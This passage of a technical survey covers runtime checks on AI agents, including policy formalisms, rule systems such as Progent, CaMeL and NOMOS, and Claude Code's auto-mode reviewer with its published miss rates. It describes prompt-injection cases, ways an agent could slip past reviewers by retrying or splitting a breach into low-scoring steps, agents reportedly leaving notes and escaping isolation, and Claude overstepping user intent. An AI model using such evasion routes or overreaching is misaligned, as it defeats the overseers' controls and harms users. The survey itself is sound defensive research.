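Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has a record of the program's past steps but no information about its future steps or what it would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. When a run breaks such a rule, it does so at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. More exactly:

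```
If a run breaks the rule, there is some step i such that every
run beginning with the same first i steps also breaks the rule.
```

The email rule is a safety property, nearly identical to one of Schneider's examples, which forbids sending messages after a file has been read. A monitor can enforce the email rule by remembering only whether the agent has read anything restricted.

| Restricted records read so far? | Next request | Monitor's response |
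|---|---|---|
| No | Read a restricted table | Allow, and change the answer to "yes" |
| No | Anything else, including external email | Allow |
| Yes | External email | Refuse |
| Yes | Anything else | Allow |

The `has_read_restricted` value in the Cedar rule for AgentCore does the same job. Schneider's monitor halts the program, whereas coding agents usually continue after a refusal. He notes that a monitor could enforce the same rules if it notified the program instead of halting it. The monitor in *VIGIL* (2026) also applies safety properties to an agent's whole sequence of tool calls.

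Schneider's example of an unenforceable rule is that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. However long a customer has waited, the service could still arrive at the next step, so the rule is never violated at a definite point. The report agent must also deliver its report eventually. A monitor can stop the agent from doing the wrong thing, but it can't make the agent deliver the report by halting it.

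Adding a deadline makes the violation definite, because anyone can check at 5 p.m. on Friday whether the report has arrived. But the monitor can't enforce the deadline, because it can't stop time from passing. It could enforce a limit of 500 steps by halting the agent at step 500, but if the agent hadn't finished the report by then, the finance director wouldn't get it.

Observing a single run can't show whether an email reveals the revenue figures, because that depends on whether the agent would have written something different if the figures had been different. Schneider points out that monitors which claim to control information flow in fact enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. The email rule is stricter because it also blocks an email that only moves a meeting to Tuesday.

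Strictness alone is a poor goal, since a monitor that blocks everything satisfies every safety property. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), therefore ask for both soundness, meaning that no forbidden run gets through, and transparency, meaning that the monitor leaves permitted runs essentially unchanged. Neither guarantees that the agent finishes its task properly. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that runtime monitors for agents offer guarantees only for one step or a short stretch of steps, and that no current system reliably extends safety from single actions to whole tasks at scale.

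### Holding back and changing actions

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can insert actions or hold them back. For example, if a confirmation must follow every payment, the monitor can hold each payment until the program requests the confirmation, then release both. It doesn't release a payment if the program never requests the confirmation.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that this doesn't hold for a check that must decide on each irreversible action immediately. If the check allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow. If it refuses, it may block a run that would have followed the rule. Ray also proves that a check that can substitute a different action can't enforce any more rules, although a good substitute may let the agent get more work done.

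Delaying an action is awkward in the agent loop because the model usually reads the result of one tool call before requesting the next. An agent that learns its payment is "pending" might wait for it to go through and never send the confirmation. Delays work better when the agent doesn't need the final result. An outbox could hold external email for an hour, and Railway's 48-hour delay similarly protects deleted volumes.

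Tether checks what a whole command, such as a script, does before making its file changes permanent. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and sends network requests through a proxy. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them, along with any requests the proxy has intercepted.

### A formula for rules about earlier steps

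Kaptein and colleagues describe every rule about an agent's behaviour, which they call a policy, as one kind of function. Their paper is conceptual, and two of its authors work for the vendor Kyvvu, but the mathematics is simple enough to check by hand:

```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

- **A** is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class.
- **P** is the execution path so far, including the result of each step.
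- **s\*** is the proposed action, both its type ("send email") and its details (the recipient and the text).
- **Σ** is information shared across the organisation, such as which other agents have read restricted data.

The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can recompute any decision. The company sets the thresholds that determine whether the policy engine allows, pauses or blocks the action.

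Ordinary access control is a special case:

```
π = 0 if A's permissions include this type of action
π = 1 otherwise
```

This version ignores the path, the details of the action and the shared information. Suppose the agent searches the web in one run and emails a summary to an outsider, and in another run it reads unpublished revenue figures and emails those to the outsider. The agent and the type of action are the same, so access control must allow both emails or refuse both. A policy that uses the path P can allow the first and refuse the second.

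An instruction in the prompt changes how likely the model is to propose each action, but it doesn't evaluate the action proposed. If an instruction cut the share of runs in which the agent tries to leak the figures from 5% to 0.5%, a company could expect 5 attempts in 1,000 runs instead of 50. All five would succeed, because no part of the system calculates π before the email goes out.

Kaptein and colleagues' conclusion that only a runtime check can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps is slightly too strong. A company could also prevent the leak by removing the email tool. But that would block harmless emails too, so a company that wants to keep them needs a check that considers the agent's earlier steps.

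One of the paper's example policies applies this to the quarterly report. The company rates each data source's sensitivity from 0 to 5. When the agent tries to send anything outside the company, the policy returns the highest rating among the sources the agent has read so far, divided by 5. For any other action, it returns 0.

| Proposed action | Highest level read before it | Access control | Path policy |
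|---|---|---|---|
| Read new customer accounts (level 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read unpublished revenue (level 4) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw charts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Email the report to an outsider | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The agent has permission for all four actions, so access control returns 0 each time. The path policy returns 0.8 for the email because of what the agent read two steps earlier. It would also return 0.8 for a web search at that point, since a search query sends text outside the company. An agent that read the revenue before looking up competitors' prices might therefore not finish its research, though it would if it looked up the prices first.

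A company will usually have several policies, so the engine combines their results:

```
v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)...
```

Kaptein and colleagues interpret the combined score v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct only if the policies' violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, but if all ten respond to the same database read, the true probability could be as low as 0.1. They say in one place that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of policies, but later correctly warn that many low scores can together block an action that none would block alone.

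Human approval can also have less effect than a company expects. Another example policy returns 1 for an external action until the path contains an approval, and 0 afterwards. Once the finance director approves the email, this policy returns 0, but the sensitivity policy still returns 0.8. An engine set to block anything above 0.5 would still block the email, unless somebody had written an exception for approved actions into the sensitivity policy.

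Kaptein and colleagues propose limiting the total expected score across a fleet of agents, counting only the last step of each task. Taken literally, this limit would miss a leak whenever the agent did something harmless afterwards. If the report agent emails the revenue and then saves a copy of the report, its final step scores 0.

### Two agents and an information barrier

The company could instead split the job between two agents. A finance agent can read the revenue tables but can't send email, and a communications agent can send email but can't read the tables. Neither can leak the figures alone, but they can still do it together:

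1. The finance agent reads the unpublished revenue.
2. It asks the communications agent to write a covering note, and includes the figures in the request.
3. The communications agent emails the note to an outside analyst.

The communications agent's own path contains a message from a colleague, a draft and an email, so a policy that used only this path would find no restricted read and would allow the email. The policy has to get the missing fact from Σ. When the finance agent reads the tables, the engine records that this agent now holds information from one side of the barrier. In the version that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the engine would then refuse step 2 because the request crosses to the other side.

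Banks use information barriers to separate advisers who know about a pending deal from traders who could profit from it. Ligatti and colleagues note that even monitors that can only halt a program can enforce these barriers, called Chinese Wall policies. In theory, a monitor can therefore enforce an information barrier between agents, provided it observes both agents and the messages between them.

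Refusing every request across the barrier may be too strict, since the finance agent might only be asking for the usual cover page. The engine could instead pass the restriction along with the message, so that the communications agent could draft the page but not email it outside. The communications agent's reply can also carry information back. Kaptein and colleagues think that the sensitivity level and any barrier markings should return with the reply, but they treat the full question of what to pass between agents as unsolved.

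### Obligations and exemptions

Most policy engines answer only whether an agent may do something. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that companies also need rules about what an agent must do afterwards. Deontic logic is the logic of permission and duty, and their system, AgenticRei, uses it to express four kinds of rule. For the quarterly report, they might be:

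- **Prohibition:** the agent may not send restricted figures outside the company.
- **Permission:** it may do so if the finance director has signed an approval. A separate rule gives this permission priority over the prohibition.
- **Obligation:** after sending the figures, the agent must record the disclosure within a day.
- **Dispensation, or exemption:** it need not record the disclosure if the company has already published the figures.

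Joshi and colleagues give a similar example from banking. A payments agent must not make a high-value payment without the treasury's approval. If it makes the payment, it must file a report with the US financial crime authority within 15 days, unless the law exempts the other party.

They also let policy authors write rules about whole categories. A rule about health records automatically covers genetic test results once somebody lists them as health records. The report agent's company could write one rule about "restricted records" and add new tables to that category later, but somebody would still have to classify each table.

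Joshi and colleagues say that engines such as Cedar mostly cannot express these policies. This is too strong for prohibitions with exceptions, because a Cedar author can write the exception into the prohibition, though an explicit priority is easier to audit, especially when two departments wrote the conflicting rules. The argument is stronger for obligations, since Cedar has no construct for a duty that follows from a permitted action.

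Schneider's result applies here too, because a check can refuse an email but can't make an agent record the disclosure tomorrow. AgenticRei adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result, where the model reads it like any other instruction. Separate software tracks the deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the engine reliably issues the obligation, but that monitoring and audit must establish whether the agent fulfils it.

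A company can sometimes avoid the problem by reversing the order. If the agent must record the disclosure before sending the email, the check can block the email until the record exists. Or the harness can write the record itself as it sends the email. Ligatti and colleagues studied this kind of inserted action.

AgenticRei is a prototype. It simulates verifying signed approvals, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to production agent software. Their evidence for it is worked examples and preliminary timings.

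### Working out what an action does

All these models assume the monitor has an accurate description of each action. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. PocketOS's rule did not meet this condition because it covered only git commands.

The text of a command may not be enough, as an example from Sistla and colleagues shows. An agent may upload status reports to an outside website but not the company's inventory of servers:

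1. The agent uploads `report.txt`, which contains nothing sensitive. Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory into `report.txt`.
3. The agent runs exactly the same upload command again. Tether refuses.

Tether gives each file a sensitivity label and passes the label on whenever a program copies the file, so the agent can't remove the label however many temporary copies it makes. Tether finds out what a command does by recording its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open files or use the network.

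If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether can't in general tell from the system calls whether any of the first file's contents ended up in the second. It assumes they did, so it sometimes blocks harmless work. If the agent itself reads a sensitive file, Tether also treats what the agent writes afterwards as sensitive. For example, once the agent has read the revenue figures, its notes for an unrelated meeting would count as sensitive too.

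The quarterly report poses a further difficulty because its figures come from a database. Tether can detect and block database queries, but it can't follow data through them in the same detail, so the company would need another way to label the results. Rules about where data may go also don't cover every kind of harm. An agent could put the wrong revenue figure in the report without breaking any of these rules.

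### Where the probabilities come from

A program with reliable records can check some rules exactly, without estimating probabilities. Ray's examples include a daily limit on payments to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But a rule against emailing personal information to strangers depends on what counts as personal information, and a model or other classifier will sometimes get that wrong.

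The formula of Kaptein and colleagues requires a policy's scores to match how often violations actually occur. If a policy returns 0.7 for a large group of actions, about 70% of them should be violations. Checking this requires many recorded runs in which people have marked the real violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that not enough of these records exist yet. Kyvvu's own engine instead treats its scores as measures of severity. The 0.8 in the worked example is one sensitivity level divided by another, so it isn't based on observed violations either.

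When violations are rare, most of the actions that even a fairly accurate check blocks can be harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 outgoing emails contain a breach, and the check misses 10% of breaches and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless emails. It would block nine breaches and about 200 harmless emails. A less strict threshold would let more harmless emails through, but also more breaches.

Ray proves that, for a single decision, the information available to the check limits how good this trade-off can be, whatever rule or combination of models the check uses. More information can improve the best possible trade-off and never worsens it. Claude Code's model reviewer doesn't receive file contents or tool results, so it has a limit that a better model could not remove.

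Ray's limit assumes that the check doesn't influence what it later evaluates. But an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else, so error rates measured on recorded runs may not hold once the check starts blocking actions. An attacker can also rewrite a request to look harmless, and a threshold set on ordinary requests doesn't account for that.

An agent could do the same without an attacker. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan around the checks, for example by choosing steps that each score low but add up to a breach. In March 2026, they called this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. It looked weaker by that summer, after agents in OpenAI's tests left notes for one another and found a way out of their isolated environment.

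### Keeping shared records up to date

The information barrier works only if the engine's shared records are current. Suppose the finance agent reads the revenue and passes it on, but the record of the read takes a fifth of a second to reach every copy of the engine. During that time, the engine may allow a request from the communications agent that the barrier should block.

The company can make every decision wait until all the copies agree, but this slows agents that have nothing to do with the barrier. Kaptein and colleagues consider delayed updates good enough for most policies and would require agreement only for the most sensitive barriers. Kyvvu's engine uses delayed updates, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge it may miss violations when many agents act at once. The records are small, mostly markings and counters, so the overhead comes from coordinating the copies rather than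 storing them.

A shared engine can also fail, and the company must then either halt every agent that depends on it or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues argue that halting is the only acceptable choice where regulations require a guarantee.

Their model also covers only one organisation. If the communications agent belonged to an outside agency, the two companies would have to agree on what each could learn about the other's data, whose records to trust and who would be liable for a leak. Kaptein and colleagues leave these questions to later research.

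## Tests of automated checks: written rules and model reviewers

Some automated checks compare each tool call with written rules, and others have a model review it, as Claude Code does in auto mode. Researchers and vendors have tested both kinds, mostly on benchmarks, and the results depend a lot on who wrote the rules and who chose the test cases.

### How three rule systems decide

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response. The rule against emailing restricted records might look like this:

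```
rule @no_restricted_email
trigger send_email
check
    recipient_is_external
    has_read_restricted
enforce
    stop
end
```

The two conditions are short Python functions that return true or false. When the agent tries to send an email, AgentSpec runs both functions and ends the task if both return true. The functions have access to the record of the agent's earlier steps, so the second can check whether the agent has read a restricted table. A rule can also make AgentSpec ask the user, run a different action, or prompt the agent's own model to reconsider, although the last option makes the outcome less predictable.

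Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, so a person doesn't need to write them for every task. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The agent may discover halfway through that it needs another tool, so the model can propose new rules as the task goes on. Planted text could influence those proposals. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules using an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions fits inside another. With the quarterly report, this might go as follows:

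1. The user asks for a report and names the auditor who should receive it. The model writes rules that allow the database queries, a web search and email to the auditor's address.
2. The agent reads a template that calls for charts, and the model proposes a rule allowing the chart tool. The solver finds that the new rules allow more than the old ones, so Progent asks for approval.
3. The model proposes limiting the queries to one quarter. The new rules allow less, so Progent applies them automatically.
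4. A web page contains planted text asking for a copy of the report. Even if the text fools the model into proposing a new email address, the solver detects the expansion and Progent asks for approval again.

A company can have a person answer these requests, or set Progent to approve or refuse them all automatically.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls. A second model, with no access to tools, reads untrusted material such as web pages. CaMeL runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can apply a security policy before each tool call.

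Text on a web page can't add an email to the report task, because the first model finished writing the program before anything loaded the page. A policy could also refuse the planned email if its text came from the finance tables and the recipient had no right to see them. An email that only rescheduled a meeting would contain no data from those tables, so CaMeL could allow it, while the simple email rule would block it.

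### What the rules stopped, and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of danger. They report that it caught over 90% of unsafe executions. In their counts by category, the agent wrote code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share is 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. Wang and colleagues also inspected the flagged programs themselves and judged about one in six harmless.

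They had also based the rules on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The test is good evidence that the language can express many useful rules, but weaker evidence that a company's rules would catch dangers nobody had described to it.

In a test with a robot agent, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without it, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The agent completed 54.3% of safe tasks with AgentSpec, down from 58.6%. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds, a negligible delay for agents that needed 10 to 25 seconds per task.

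Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with instructions planted in some of the material. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even though every expansion was approved automatically. The first set of rules accounted for most of the reduction, since attacks succeeded in only 2.5% of cases when Progent never updated it. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, which few people in the approval experiments showed.

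On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

Progent did less well in an October 2026 retest. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%.

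Most of the successful attacks occurred when the request didn't name the account to pay, such as an instruction to pay a bill "like last month". A rule written from such a request can't restrict the recipient. Yu and colleagues' own system, NOMOS, takes its rules from the bank's written policy, which allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also refused a legitimate payment to an account number that appeared only in the bill.

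Yu and colleagues work for Corners, which developed NOMOS, so they had a reason to want Progent to do badly. They acknowledge that their test had only 16 ordinary tasks and that the difference between the two systems on those tasks was not statistically significant. In 8 of 288 attack runs, NOMOS let the agent send an unrequested payment to someone the user had paid before, because the policy permitted it.

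The drop in task completion with CaMeL varies even more by model. Yu and colleagues, summarising the original 2025 results, report that CaMeL stopped all attacks for some models but reduced the share of tasks completed by 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

| Check and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the check | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the check |
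|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, tested by Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% |
| Progent on AgentDojo banking, tested by Yu and colleagues | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
| NOMOS on AgentDojo banking, tested by Yu and colleagues | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, main configuration | Zero with the check for some models | 84%, 77% |

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Planted text in the applicant database reached the messaging agent as part of another agent's request. The messaging agent treated that request as its user's instruction, planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own plan correctly.

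This kind of failure was rare in their larger benchmark. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with a new version that keeps instructions and untrusted data separate when agents communicate. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new version, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The agents ran with no security policies, so the results test the fixed plan but not the rules about where data may go. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, is an author of this study.

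A check made before an action can also miss problems that arise during it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested an external layer of rules on simulated robots in 1,000 trials. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and the other methods that checked actions beforehand did equally well. But when conditions changed during an action, those other methods detected none of the violations. The external layer reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2% because it kept monitoring.

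### The difficulty of writing good rules

A language model can turn a company's existing written policies into rules within minutes, but Yu and colleagues found that many of these rules don't work. Their model turned a clause about authenticating users into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Another rule would have required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status.

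Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for a retailer because of structural faults like these. It found the faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, without using a model. A more capable model made some of the same mistakes. One rule from an earlier trial looked sound but would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying old runs, which a company could also do before switching on a new rule.

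With the repaired rules, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed more of its tasks. For the retailer, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

Wang and colleagues also had a model write rules for AgentSpec. These rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some covered only the files named in the examples. For the robot, the model turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

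People can write better rules, but they have to know what to forbid. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on policies being both correct and complete. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule system, concedes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, though this at least makes it easier to find and fix.

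Written rules help most when an agent's tools don't already refuse forbidden changes. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of a cheap agent's observed failures left the system in a wrong state without an error message, for example after the agent cancelled a booking against policy. Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written rules from that study raised the agent's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. The same approach added little in a retail system whose tools already refused forbidden changes. A company that controls its own booking system may therefore do better to build the rules into that system, where they also apply to people and ordinary scripts.

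### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode checks what the agent reads as well as what it does. Anthropic described the first version as working like this:

1. When a tool returns a result, a separate check scans it for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning that the agent will read along with the result.
2. When the agent requests an action, the harness immediately allows reads, edits inside the project folder and anything covered by a narrow allow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python program.
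3. A reviewing model, then Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives a quick yes or no on every other action, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.
5. If it still decides to block, the harness refuses the action and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way to do the task.

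The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, its replies to the user or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's reasoning and replies because they could include arguments that a dangerous action was safe or that the user had already approved it, and those arguments might lead the reviewer to allow the action.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

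If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent picks a job number, the reviewer can't determine from the information it has whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up.

### The first published error rates

Anthropic published three tests of auto mode. One covered harmless actions, using 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees. The other two covered dangerous actions, one using 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted and the other using 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

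| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks but roughly triples the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic chose this trade-off because a reviewer that wrongly blocked one action in twelve would interrupt people almost as often as the permission prompts it replaced.

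The 17% is very uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 9% to 30% if the cases were a random sample, but they weren't. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In the later comparison with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands, which is within that interval, but the comparison used a different kind of case.

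In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes). The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, and the reviewer treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

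Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on cases like this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They used 128 prompts that deliberately left the user's permission unclear. A miss rate on such prompts measures something different from the 17%, because many everyday requests are clear.

### Tests by outside companies

In a two-week trial with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

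Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across seen and unseen attacks combined. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the new version blocked, and a stricter reviewer could have achieved the same improvement by blocking more actions of every kind.

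Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model, and kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with OpenAI's reviewer agent switched on, was 5.83%.

This impressive result is due more to the models than to auto mode. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models (about two in 2,160, if these were the same three models), so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's reviewer made a much larger difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

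Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are similar, and if each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attackers who could practise on the current one might do better. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

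Simon Willison gave an example of an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could catch. A project's instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests, and the program secretly sends data to an attacker. The agent's command looks like ordinary setup, and the reviewer never sees the harmful code. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

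### The error rates applied to a fleet

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. The number of dangerous actions is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable rate. With auto mode's first published error rates, the results would be:

| | Harmless actions blocked per day | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
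| Quick answer only | about 8,500 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | about 400 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Nearly two dangerous actions would get through each day, or about 620 a year. Because the 17% is uncertain, the daily number could range from one to three. The company would also see about 48 wrong blocks for every correct one.

If a person spent 30 seconds on each blocked action, reviewing a day's worth would take about three and a half hours. That is far more manageable than approving every action by hand, but the person would mostly see harmless actions, and people stop reading carefully when that happens. Auto mode instead sends the refusal back to the agent, which usually needs one more attempt.

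An agent may also get a dangerous action past the reviewer by trying repeatedly. If it tried three versions and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 43%. In practice the reviewer would probably judge similar attempts similarly, so the true figure may be lower. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a refusal, but the agent could ignore that instruction.

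Small error rates also add up over a long task. In a run of 50 reviewed actions, a 0.4% chance of a wrong block at each step gives an 18% chance of at least one. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. That rate for rules is per run, so it can't be compared directly with auto mode's 0.4% per action.

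At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, mistaken blocks alone would produce that figure if sessions had about 26 reviewed actions each.

### Rules or reviewers

People who prefer rules want to know in advance what a check will do. A rule gives the same answer to the same request, and an auditor can look up why it refused an action. Rules are also fast. NOMOS made each decision in microseconds without calling a model. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which a model reviews each change, the average simulation took 74% longer with that system.

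The case for model reviewers is that nobody can list every dangerous action beforehand. In one incident at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A written rule could have blocked it too, but only if somebody had thought of that site or had accepted the inconvenience of limiting uploads to approved destinations.

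Some requirements suit one approach better than the other. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, considers an agent that buys supplies for a company. Software can easily check that a supplier is on the approved list, or that a person has approved any purchase above €5,000. But it can't turn "rank suppliers fairly" into a test to run before each action, and Koch would leave that requirement to audits and human review. A model reviewer could try to judge fairness, but the company would have little basis for trusting its answer.

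Model reviewers can miss real violations and report false ones without warning. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged 207 cases from customer service agents and found violations in 77% of them, while people found violations in 20%. The model missed only 4 real violations but raised 121 false alarms. When *PROBE* trained another model to provoke violations, the judge's count for one policy rose from 133 to 302, but an exact rule confirmed none of the additional ones. The trained model had apparently learned to fool the judge. This judge reviewed finished conversations, so its error rates don't apply to auto mode, but a model reviewer that decides on live actions could have the same weakness.

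A reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both come from the same company. Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of the real cases, which were all mistakes by Claude, but only 5.7% of the synthetic leaks. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but so could the different kinds of danger in the two sets. A better test would give the same actions to reviewers from several companies. This is technically possible, since *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer.

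Written rules can still contain a model's mistakes when a model writes them, as in Progent and NOMOS. But the model makes those mistakes before the agent acts, when people can inspect the rules and test them on old runs. A model reviewer makes a new judgement each time, and changing the model can change its judgements.

Few tests compare rules and model reviewers on the same actions. *ToolGuardian* gave both the same policy and found the model's results encouraging. But the model received a structured description of each tool and a fixed format for its answer, which made its task much easier than reading a raw session. *ToolGuardian* concludes that models can help interpret a policy, but that the policy should remain explicit so that others can test it.

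The two approaches also work together. In Claude Code, deny rules apply before the model reviewer sees an action, so a mistake by the reviewer can't override them. Since the Apollo trial, Anthropic has described "hard denies" for actions the reviewer should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the company. The reviewer still has to recognise these actions, so a hard deny is less certain to work than a deny rule that names a tool.

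A second layer of defense can stop most of the attacks that get past the first. In AgentDojo, attacks using planted instructions succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 0.5% of the time with Progent's rules added. Shi and colleagues paired the rules with a resistant model, not a separate reviewer, but the reasoning is similar. An attack has to get past both layers, and the second helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first.

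## What laws and official guidance require

The law gives little guidance on whether a company should use written rules, model reviewers or human approval. The main binding text, the EU AI Act, requires effective human oversight for certain uses of AI but mostly leaves the method to the companies involved. US agencies and Singapore have published guidance specifically for agents, but it is voluntary. The texts differ in whom they bind, what result they require, and whether they name a mechanism that could stop an action.

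### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. The provider, which is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
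- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The stop button is the most concrete mechanism in the article. Otherwise, the provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the company using it) to put in place. These must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, so a company using Codex for a high-risk purpose would be unwise to leave the approval log at its default setting, which is off.

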